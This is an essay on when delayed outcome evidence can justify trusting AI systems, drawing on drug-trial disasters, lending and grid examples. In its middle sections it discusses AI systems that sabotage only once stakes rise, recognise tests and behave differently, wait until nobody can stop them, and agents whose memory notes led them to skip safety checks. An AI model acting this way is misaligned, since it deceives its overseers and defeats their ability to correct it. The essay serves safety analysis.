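Here γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from −1 to 1, stopping after 50 steps causes an error of at most 0.09. If a catastrophe increases the width of the reward range from 2 to 2,000, the limit on the error rises to 93, which is far too large to be useful.

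A monitor trained to predict objections would have few examples to learn from, because users rarely object to software that works. It might still detect that the agent had removed a safety margin without asking, which would be useful to know.

Of these methods, advance approval offers the best protection if the overseer is cautious. An engineer who doesn't understand why a change works can keep the old software even without foreseeing the disaster. But an engineer who wrongly believes the change is harmless will approve it. MONA removes one reason for the AI to pursue plans that its overseer doesn't understand, but it does nothing about a mistake that the AI and the overseer share.

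### Checking a substitute before the result arrives

The best available way to check an early measure is to look at similar cases whose late results are already in. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies. If six quarters of data turn out to be enough for many job programmes, officials can reasonably rely on six quarters for the next one. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar result in business. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. The researchers had to wait the 18 months to learn this, but the finding can help with later decisions of the same kind.

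A new kind of AI work has no such library, but intermediate results can provide a partial check. A hospital that relies on the one-month blood test can measure kidney function at three months and see whether the test predicted it. If it didn't, the hospital should stop relying on the test. A correct prediction is weaker evidence in the test's favor, because some damage may begin only in month five.

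Developers can also plant faults, so that they know the right answer immediately. In another part of their study, Sun and colleagues made five changes to each of 100 software projects. Each change altered what the documentation promised, but the project's existing tests still passed. The best model scored 0.73 out of 1 for explaining what had changed. A developer could test a human overseer the same way in an afternoon. Such tests measure how well monitors and overseers catch the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

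The equivalent for a simulator is to replay old decisions without revealing how they turned out. The success of the 7B simulator suggests that training can tolerate a fair amount of inaccuracy. But the outcomes it predicted less accurately were ones it could represent, and Liang and colleagues did not test a simulator that left out an entire kind of harm.

None of these checks stays valid indefinitely, because a signal can become less reliable once an AI system trains on it. Clicks predicted sales until advertisers started writing clickbait. If an AI system designs drugs to pass the blood test, it will tend to find some that pass for reasons unrelated to healthy kidneys. The hospital would then have to recheck the test on the new drugs and wait another twelve months for the follow-up results.

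## Whether a good record on checkable tasks justifies trust where there is only one chance

When a task can be done only once, late results from other tasks may still show whether to trust the system that performs it. Suppose an AI system wrote a power grid's new control software after writing programs for 30,000 smaller jobs, such as running pumps and timing traffic lights. The results of all those jobs are now known, and none of the programs failed seriously. The grid's engineers can't observe a disaster that has never happened, but they could trust the new software because of the system's record, much as patients trust an experienced surgeon.

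This reply doesn't dispute the argument against relying on late evidence. The results came too late to prevent failures in the 30,000 jobs, but they arrived in time for the decision about the grid. The reply has three premises of its own:

1. The new task resembles the old ones in the ways that determine success.
2. The system behaves the same way when more is at stake.
3. The record is long enough to rule out rare failures.

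### How long the record has to be

If the jobs are independent, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. The grid is one more job, so if the other premises hold, the same limit applies to its risk of failure.

Engineers might accept such a risk for a blackout. But if failure would kill all eight billion people, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean an expected 800,000 deaths. To bring the limit down to 1 in a million, the system would need to complete 3 million jobs without a serious failure. Even a record that long is little help if the grid differs from the earlier jobs in some important way.

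### Whether the new task resembles the old ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gives the example of the Mars Observer in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, built up during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and understood the physics, but tests on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of leakage in zero gravity.

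Some first attempts succeed. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) cites the moon landing and attributes such successes to practice in safer settings that were similar enough to the real one. Similarity is a matter of degree. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post contrasts the first rocket to reach orbit with a space capsule built exactly like ten others that have already returned safely.

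With AI agents, it can be hard to tell in advance which tasks are similar enough for a good record on one to justify trust on another. *SINGED* (2026) tested agents that chose software components, some of which produced correct outputs but also had a hidden, forbidden effect. On new versions of the original tasks, having the agents compare all the candidates reduced these effects from 22 in 108 trials to 4. On a different set of tasks, comparing all the candidates made almost no difference (25 in 60 trials, compared with 26). A developer who had seen only the first result would have expected far too much from this policy on the second set.

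A model's safety record in conversation may also be poor evidence that it will act safely as an agent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that two models acting as agents passed about 46% and 23% of safety tests on average. The best results, for a few combinations of model and risk, were 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation. The two exercises covered different models and topics, so the change of task may explain only part of the gap.

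Two tasks can also match in every respect that people thought to check and still differ in one that matters. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) imagines someone asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a home garage. The generator works as advertised, and the owner publishes the plans. But the design can easily be turned into a bomb, which the AI would have said if the owner had asked. Thousands of earlier machines that worked as advertised would not have revealed the problem, because none of them could be turned into a bomb. Wentworth also cites leaded petrol, whose worst effects could not have shown up in a short laboratory test.

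An AI could suggest which questions to ask, but people would still have to judge its answers. Wentworth compares these people to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to tell which adviser is right. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in almost every field. That describes ordinary research fairly well, but it applies less well to a claim like the first adviser's, which people can test only by setting off the powder.

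If one adviser has been right about a hundred things the lord could check, the lord has a reason to believe the warning. That reason is good only if neither adviser has been waiting for an occasion like this to tell its first lie.

### Whether the system behaves the same when the stakes differ

Yudkowsky points out that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion. They may be just as clever and dishonest in both cases, but can see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. An AI system could behave like this only if it could tell the two situations apart.

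Current models can partly tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. The best classifier for each model scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from deployment prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models contain information about whether they are being tested, but not that they act on it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which leading models identified tests more often than chance, though the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. It also warns against treating the recognition of tests as a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

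One outside evaluator has already declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the error can go either way. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences.

The system's ability to recognize tests doesn't directly undermine its record of 30,000 jobs, because those jobs were real. But it could treat the grid differently just by recognizing that a power grid matters more than a traffic light, which is probably much easier than recognizing a test.

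A good record on small jobs is evidence against sabotage only if a saboteur would sometimes have given itself away on them. Suppose the engineers think there is a 5% chance that the system is a saboteur that will do every small job well and sabotage the first important one. An honest system that never makes mistakes would produce the same record, so after 30,000 perfect jobs the chance is still 5%. If the saboteur instead mistook 1% of small jobs for important ones and gave itself away, 300 perfect jobs would reduce the chance to about 0.3%.

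An agent's behaviour can change with the stakes even if it has no bad intention. *The Memory Trap* (2026) studied agents that write notes to themselves and use them in later tasks. The agents wrote the notes during routine clean-up chores, then faced situations with much more at stake. They took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time without the notes, but with them the rate rose to between 66% and 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 35% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.7. For example, after a user asked an agent to stop requesting confirmation, the resulting note also led it to skip safety checks it could have run itself.

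Higher stakes can also make a model more careful. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined agents whose memories encouraged them to please users at the expense of safety. In a life-threatening medical case, Claude Sonnet 4 recognized the danger and put the user's safety first. The evidence that the stakes made the difference is mainly the model's own account of its reasons, which may not be what caused the behaviour. But if that account is correct, a record from sales or customer service would make the model look less safe than it would be in medicine. Developers can't assume that the stakes make no difference, and they don't know in advance whether higher stakes will make a model more or less careful.

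### Whether developers can repair what the record reveals

Developers fix the faults they find while building a record on checkable tasks, so the system that reaches the critical task should be better than the one that started. Wentworth argues that this can fail because the faults become harder to see. Suppose a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, and the customers are no better off. Training an AI on human ratings similarly fixes some faults but teaches the AI to produce others that raters overlook.

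Late results are harder to fake than a rater's approval, because a flooded street is obvious however good the pump's software looked, but they still leave out harms that nobody measures.

Wentworth considers whether this argument proves too much, since real organizations constantly hide problems and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. This explains why hidden problems could become more dangerous, but not how many will stay hidden.

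One reader objected that iteration can partly succeed. Even if training on ratings removes some problems and hides others, it may still improve a system enough to make it safe. Wentworth replied that companies will do the easy fixing anyway, and that extra research on such training would change the outcome only in a narrow range of cases. Wentworth put the probability close to 1 that relying on iteration will fail to align highly capable AI. The objection is a good one. Analogies about executives and generators show how iteration can fail, but they can't support a probability that high.

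Max Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) attempts a positive case. Harms imagines an AI of roughly human ability, running as thousands of copies. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, but the training is imperfect. Extremely careful staff read its reasoning, study its internal workings and set traps for it. Harms asks whether they could gradually repair the remaining flaws, and gives rough odds for three ways they could fail:

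- a sudden jump in the AI's abilities (25%)
- deception or hidden problems (50%)
- confusion about what corrigibility means (70%)

If the three failures are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If they tend to occur together, the chance could be as high as 30%. Both figures are based on guesses, and the scenario leaves out politics and competition between companies. Harms agrees with Wentworth that the plan would probably fail, but doubts that anyone can know this in advance.

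Harms and Wentworth disagree largely about what behaviour can reveal. Harms compares the AI to a student who gets a cookie for each correct algebra answer. The student might understand algebra, know a few tricks or be cheating with smart glasses. A teacher can set harder questions, look for hidden devices and leave the room, and each test the student passes is further evidence of understanding. Wentworth replied in the comments that people who rely on indirect measurements like these usually aren't measuring what they think they are. Training rewards an AI for looking corrigible and puts no direct pressure on how it thinks.

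"Delayed ground truth and the harms that arrive before it" is right that a good record on checkable tasks can justify trust in skill, because a student who can solve every kind of algebra problem has the skill that matters. Such a record is much weaker evidence of motives, since a student who loves algebra and one who only wants cookies as a reward may give identical answers until the cookies stop.

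### The first critical try

Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2022 that people must get the alignment of superintelligent AI right on the "first critical try", because if an AI far more capable than humans turned against them, everyone would die and nobody could try again. Christiano agrees that there is only one such try but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks they can learn a great deal, for instance by building small models of alignment failures. Christiano worries more that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

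In the 2026 post, Yudkowsky says his claim is that researchers can't learn enough from earlier systems, not that they can't learn anything. His reason is that every safe experiment uses an AI that can't yet kill everyone, and the first dangerous AI will differ in many other ways too. Commenters disagreed about whether Christiano had described Yudkowsky's earlier position fairly. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Sam Marks wrote that the real disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from earlier systems. Marks expects work with weaker AIs to reduce the risk substantially if there is enough time and the weaker systems resemble the later ones. The loss of the Mars Observer shows that careful preparation can fall short, but not how much preparation AI needs.

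Having only one try doesn't by itself make a task dangerous. Carlsmith notes that the first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but hardly anyone needs to worry about it. He takes the critical try with AI to be the first time that AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and asks whether it has to happen at all. People might keep any single system from getting that much power by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Doing the same for a group of systems would be harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others. If several systems sought power separately over a long period, people would have more time to stop one before the next began.

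Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes another way to get more than one try. Its safeguards, like the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, would let developers catch and correct a misaligned model after building or even deploying it. The aim is sensible, but the means of correction can fail too. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, the Viking 1 lander received a software update meant to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so engineers could never send another update. One commenter fairly pointed out that more careful work on Earth could have prevented the mistake. With AI, the safeguards also have to work against a system that might try to disable them.

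### Raising the stakes in small steps

A manager could work up from ten dollars to a billion by doubling the sum each time an employee returns it, which takes 27 doublings. If the employee is honest up to $1 million and steals anything larger, the manager loses about $1.3 million and learns the truth long before risking the billion. Small steps therefore work well when the fault appears while the loss is still bearable.

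Small steps also take time, because the manager must check each result before the next step. If an audit takes 90 days, 27 steps take more than six and a half years. Multiplying the sum by ten at each step would take only two years, but the same employee would then steal $10 million. An operator who raises the stakes before the results arrive gets little benefit from taking small steps. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the German invasion of France in 1940, when the army crossed the border gradually but France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions.

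Extending trust in small steps doesn't expose an employee who steals only when certain of escaping punishment. That employee returns the money at every step until punishment can be ruled out. The manager could have punished a theft at any earlier step but can't punish one at the last, however small that step is. An AI system that waited until nobody could stop it would likewise pass every earlier check.

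Christiano gives reasons to doubt that AI systems would be so patient. Training continually rewards impressive performance, so it should work against systems that conceal their abilities. Researchers can also study deception in weaker systems before it becomes dangerous. Marks adds that systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to catch them. These are good reasons to raise the stakes gradually, but they don't guarantee that a system will make a detectable attempt before it can succeed.

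A good record can justify confidence that a system has the skills its earlier tasks required and lacks the faults those tasks would have exposed. It can't show how the system will use a power it has never had, or reveal a harm that none of the earlier tasks could cause. The grid's engineers could install the new software in one district, with the old software ready to take over, and run it through a very cold winter. That trial would provide better evidence than another 30,000 traffic lights, though it could still miss a failure that occurs only when the whole country depends on the software.

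## Which tasks late evidence can cover

Before relying on later results as the only independent check on an AI system, an operator can ask five questions about the task:

1. Will an informative result arrive at all?
2. Will it arrive early enough for people to respond before the harm becomes lasting (D + R < H)?
3. Could those affected bear the worst error the system might make in a single case?
4. Could they bear all the errors that might be among the unresolved cases together?
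5. Will the result still describe the system in use when it arrives?

A task can pass without a yes to all five questions. A farmer can't save a failed crop after the harvest, so the fertilizer system fails the timing question, but the farmer can bear the loss of one crop. A company might not survive the loss of its database, but with a good backup it can restore the data in time. Late evidence therefore covers a task if people can either correct each error in time or bear it. Informative results must also arrive, people must be able to bear the unresolved errors together, and the results must still describe the system in use. A result about a replaced version can still help correct a past error, for example by showing that a tax office owes a particular taxpayer a refund.

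The people who would suffer the harm should decide whether it is bearable. A wrongly refused mortgage, for example, is far harder on the family that wanted the house than on the bank.

The table applies the test to typical versions of ten tasks.

| Task | When the result arrives | What decides the answer | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | Weeks | A bad forecast leaves some unsold stock | Yes |
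| Code changes with tests and backups | Hours to weeks | Engineers can restore the old version | Yes |
| Lending decisions | Months to years | Losses add up, and rejected applicants produce no result | Under limits: a cap on unresolved loans |
| Reading screening images | Up to two years or more | A late diagnosis can be fatal, and new versions replace the tested one | Under limits: radiologists still read the images |
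| Drug dosing | Hours to years | One overdose can kill | Under limits: low doses and few patients at first |
| Emergency triage | Hours | A patient can die in the waiting room | No |
| Control of a national power grid | Seconds for common faults, decades for rare ones | One failure could cut off millions of people for months | No |
| Weapons targeting | Hours or longer | Nobody can undo a strike | No |
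| Release of an engineered organism | Years | It can multiply and spread beyond recall | No |
| Training a successor model | Perhaps only once the successor is in use | A flaw can pass into later models before anyone finds it | No |

Whether late evidence can cover a task can depend on the details. An error in forecasting demand loses a shop a little money if the product is umbrellas, but may lead to deaths if a health service is forecasting demand for a vaccine. A hospital can use late results from screening images to improve later screening only if it can still relate them to the software it runs, which may be newer than the tested version, as with the Swedish mammography trial.

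### Three tasks in numbers

A company's AI system might make 40 code changes a day. Automated tests catch most faults immediately, and the rest show up within seven days (D). Engineers then need a day to restore the old version (R), and the company keeps backups for 30 days (H). D + R is therefore eight days, well below H. At any time, 40 × 7 = 280 changes are unresolved. If 2% of them are faulty, the company has about six faults to repair, which is a few days' work for one engineer. The company switches to a new model every three months, so a result that takes a week nearly always describes the model in use.

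Late evidence covers this task, but not every change the system might make. If a change publishes customers' medical records, restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure, so someone has to check such a change before it goes live.

A lender needs to be more cautious. Suppose it makes 100 loans a day of $10,000 each and takes a year to learn whether a borrower will repay. At any time, it has 36,500 unresolved loans, worth $365 million. One bad loan costs at most $10,000, which the lender can easily bear. If the model's errors add 3 percentage points to the default rate, about 1,100 more borrowers will default, and the lender will lose about $11 million. It can cover that loss because it holds $30 million for defaults beyond those it expected.

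But the model may misjudge many similar borrowers in the same way. If a recession exposes such an error and adds 15 points to the default rate, the loss will be about $55 million and the lender will fail. To survive this, it must limit its unresolved loans to

$30 million / (15% × $10,000) = 20,000

That allows about 55 new loans a day. A cap on unresolved loans is safer than a daily limit because it automatically allows fewer new loans when outcomes take longer to learn. If the lender needed two years to learn them, the same cap would allow only 27 a day.

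The lender also needs to make some random loans to applicants it would normally reject. If it replaces its model every three months, today's results will describe a model from four versions ago. These limits protect the lender but do little for applicants whom every lender's model wrongly rejects.

Emergency triage leaves few cases unresolved at any time, but mistakes can still cause harm before they are discovered. A hypothetical hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients can safely wait. It sees 200 patients a day, and they wait three hours on average for a doctor, so only about 25 are waiting at once. In one patient out of 2,000, or about 36 a year, the system misses a condition that causes permanent harm after an hour. The doctor's examination reveals each mistake about two hours after the harm has occurred.

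Seeing fewer patients would reduce the number harmed without making any particular patient safer, but faster evidence would help. If nurses measured every waiting patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure every 20 minutes, and a doctor could come within ten, D + R would be at most 30 minutes. Late evidence would then cover the conditions that those measurements reveal in time. For 25 patients, nurses would need to do 75 checks an hour, which at two minutes each would occupy two or three nurses full-time.

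### A similar test for software security

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for deciding how much freedom to give AI systems that write, defend and attack software:

- consequence: how severe the harm is if the action is wrong
- reversibility: whether people can undo the action, and how quickly
- time-criticality: how the time available for a decision compares with the time a competent person needs to review it
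- verifiability: whether a check exists that is independent of the acting model
- adversarial exposure: whether an attacker can influence the inputs, or the action affects the models and controls themselves

The resulting levels range from a person doing the work to full autonomy. An AI system may feed random inputs to a program in an isolated test environment without supervision, but it needs a person's approval before it attacks a live system. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because an error that can be undone takes effort to fix but does no permanent harm.

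The criteria often give the same answers as the five questions, but they leave out feedback delay. Suppose an AI system tidies a company's archive, changing hundreds of records a minute. Backups keep the originals for 30 days, and nobody will open the archive until an audit in six months. Losing millions of records would matter, though losing one hardly would. Ghanem's rule could allow the system to act alone within preset limits, since each change is easy to reverse and happens too fast for human review. The system would fail the five-question test because most of the backups will have expired before the audit reveals the mistakes. Ghanem also requires people to audit a sample of the changes afterwards. That would solve the problem if they did it within 30 days, but the rule sets no deadline.

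*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), lists eleven properties to consider before delegating a task. The list includes criticality, verifiability, reversibility and how long the task takes, but it too leaves out how long people must wait to learn whether the AI did the task well.

Ghanem's criteria are stricter on lending than the five-question test, although Ghanem did not design them for lending. Applicants can manipulate what the model sees, and no independent check exists on the day of the decision, so under Ghanem's criteria the model could only advise a person. The five-question test allows automatic lending under a cap. Ghanem's concern about manipulation is a good one, because a gang that discovers a weakness in the model could exploit it for a year before the lender sees the first defaults. A lender can allow for this by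 assuming a much higher share of bad loans when it sets the cap, but it has to think of attackers first, and none of the five questions mentions them.

Ghanem would also require a human decision every time a developer retrains a model. Christiano's case for low-stakes settings depends on constant retraining, so taking weeks to approve each update would lengthen the delay and increase the losses. The requirement seems worthwhile for software that attackers might corrupt through its training data, but less so for fertilizer advice.

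Ghanem sometimes allows an action that late evidence cannot cover. For example, an AI system may have seconds to destroy a leaked encryption key, and nobody can recover the key once it is destroyed. The system may destroy it if a simple program can confirm that it is the leaked key. The two approaches don't conflict here, because the check before the action provides the protection.

Such a check is less useful if it shares the AI's blind spots. Ghanem suggests measuring this with a ratio:

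ρ = share of all work with an undetected flaw / (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate on planted flaws)

Suppose an AI programmer puts a flaw in 10% of its changes, and an AI checker misses 5% of the flaws that other people have planted. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of changes will contain an undetected flaw. If the checker instead misses 20% of the programmer's own flaws, the share is 2%, four times as high, so ρ is 4. Ghanem recommends measuring this ratio again whenever either model changes. The article reports no measurements of its own, and its claim that builders, defenders and attackers from one model family fail together is still a hypothesis.

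### How common irreversible actions are

Most of what AI agents do today appears reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls, the single requests that an agent sends to other software. About 0.8% of them (roughly 8,000) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude assigned these labels. Anthropic compared them with internal data where possible, but for privacy reasons its researchers could not inspect the underlying data. They also couldn't tell whether some actions were real or part of a test. Agents that make many small file edits contribute more calls to the sample, so the share of whole tasks that include an irreversible step is probably much higher than 0.8%. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 200 calls would have an 80% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰).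 They probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that chance.

Judging each call separately also misses harm that comes from a sequence of calls. For example, an agent might cut how long a company keeps backups from 30 days to one, then delete an old folder. The settings change is reversible, and the folder could be restored if backups still lasted 30 days. But after both calls, the folder can't be recovered if nobody notices for two days.

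About a fifth of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are in their irreversible class, R4. This is compatible with Anthropic's much smaller figure, since agents may have such tools and seldom use them. But in *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) estimates from downloads that tools which directly change something, rather than just read, grew from 27% of agent tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads do not show how often agents used the tools. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are also spreading quickly.

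If irreversible calls really are this rare, it is practical to have a person approve each one. A task with 200 calls would need one or two approvals on average. Requiring approval for all 200 would probably be less safe, because people who approve a long series of harmless actions tend to stop checking them.

### How to bring a task within reach

An operator can often make late evidence sufficient by changing how a system works, most simply by saving the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi's specification requires the software to confirm that it has made a copy before the agent acts. If the copy fails, the action keeps its original, less reversible class. The operator must also state how long the copy will last, which should be longer than D + R. Copies help only with some actions. Of 59 recorded cases in which an agent added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for relying on a private copy,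 and all 15 files could be restored exactly in a simulation.

Delaying the final step helps when the evidence already exists or will arrive soon. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that matched more than one item. In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B often went ahead with an irreversible cancellation. In 63% of those cases, its final message mentioned the other match, but only after the cancellation had gone through. If the software had held the cancellation for ten minutes, a user who read the message promptly could have stopped it.

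A cap on unresolved cases, like the lender's, limits total harm when each error is tolerable. It does not make a fatal error tolerable, so for more dangerous tasks an operator may need to expose one person or site before the rest.

A drug trial in London on 13 March 2006 shows what can happen without this precaution. It was the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. In *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report that eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of a placebo. Five of the six given the drug developed severe headaches, after a median of 60 minutes. Within 16 hours, all six were critically ill with lung injury and kidney failure. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days.

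The sixth man received the drug at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The formula for unresolved cases explains why so many people were harmed. If an infusion starts every ten minutes and the first symptoms take about an hour to appear, about six people are exposed before anyone sees a problem.

All six men had back pain within 95 minutes, so a gap of two hours between doses could have limited the harm to one man. But doctors might have dismissed a headache and a sore back, whereas after 24 hours there would have been little doubt that the drug was dangerous. The Royal Statistical Society's working party suggested treating volunteers in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo, with a "proper interval" before the next pair. With six pairs and a gap of 24 hours, dosing would have taken five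 days instead of about an hour, a delay worth accepting to spare five men.

The researchers also took blood samples, but an outside laboratory analysed them and the doctors did not have the results as the emergency developed, so the samples did not shorten the feedback delay.

A British expert group later recommended giving the first dose to only one person in trials of this kind, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, which regulators wrote after the disaster and revised in 2017, now advises dosing one person first in every group of volunteers. Researchers watch that person for a period suited to the drug, then review all the data before they treat the others. In trials with healthy volunteers, a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused should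 stop the dosing.

This works in practice. *Safety, pharmacokinetics, and antimalarial activity* describes a trial that raised the dose of a malaria drug from one group to the next. At 2,100 mg, two volunteers went first, and one received the drug while the other received a placebo. After several short-lived adverse events, the safety committee decided not to enrol the other six volunteers.

AI developers can do the same by releasing a system to one hospital ward or a small share of users. They then have to wait long enough for the harm to appear. In *Photochemical Internalization Enhanced Vaccination Is Safe, and Gives Promising Cellular Immune Responses*, researchers treated one volunteer, then another, then four more, and waited at least 40 hours each time. That wait would have been long enough to reveal the harm from TGN1412, but not from fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that Attarwala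 (2010) also discusses in *TGN1412*.

A pilot study gave fialuridine to 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first found no liver damage. In the thirteenth week of a later trial, one patient suddenly became severely ill, and the researchers stopped the treatment for everyone. Seven more patients then developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants. For those patients, H had ended before the first warning. Treating ten patients one at a time, 13 weeks apart, would have put fewer of them at risk, but it would have taken more than two years and still harmed the first.

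A cautious first dose can also miss harm that builds up with repeated use. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* notes that the volunteer who died in a 2016 trial by the company Bial was in the repeated-dose part. Similarly, a week's trial of an AI tutor won't show how years of relying on it affect a child's education.

### What to show before acting

Late evidence cannot cover some tasks, whatever the operator does. For example, an operator who releases a self-spreading organism in one valley cannot count on being able to recall it. For such tasks, the operator needs evidence before acting, from something that would fail in the same way as the real case.

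The TGN1412 researchers had plenty of evidence before the first human trial, but much of it came from monkeys. The first human dose was 1/500 of a dose the monkeys had tolerated. Scientists later developed a laboratory test that better predicts how human immune cells respond. The drug then returned to trials under another name and at a much lower dose, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*.

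Developers of an engineered organism would have to show that it cannot persist or spread outside the intended area. Suppose they design a bacterium to clean polluted soil and add a gene that kills it elsewhere. If the gene fails in one cell out of 100 million and they release a trillion cells, about 10,000 cells will have no working safeguard. A second safeguard with the same failure rate would reduce the expected number to 0.0001, but only if the two fail independently. If one mutation disables both, the second adds no protection against it. The risk also grows as the bacteria multiply, so testing the original cells is not enough.

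Grid engineers could show that the new software is physically unable to destroy a transformer, because separate equipment would disconnect the transformer first. They could test that equipment by sending it dangerous commands. The equipment would make the software's worst error much less harmful, perhaps tolerable, though it would not prove that the software is right.

Before a strike, commanders would need recent evidence of what is at the target from a source other than the AI system. They would also need someone with the time and authority to refuse the strike. The evidence also has to reach that person, which reportedly did not happen in Minab.

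A company that uses one model to build the next could test its reviewers by planting flaws in the training code. But reviewers who find nearly all of the planted flaws might still miss flaws that a model had tried to hide, so this evidence is weaker than the grid engineers' evidence. The company could also keep the new model away from users, the internet and further AI development while it looks for problems, which would limit the damage from a flaw if the containment holds.

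People also have to understand the evidence they are relying on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes questions for people who decide whether to accept a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They would identify which claims could be removed without changing the decision. They would also imagine that the decision has proved unsafe six months later, and explain what they misjudged. Good answers don't make the safety case correct, but someone who can't answer these questions shouldn't approve an irreversible action.

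The same list includes the question of what would be lost by declining or delaying. If the bacterium would clean a large city's only water supply, the developers might reasonably accept a risk that they should refuse for an abandoned factory site. They would still need to show that no safer method could clean the water in time.
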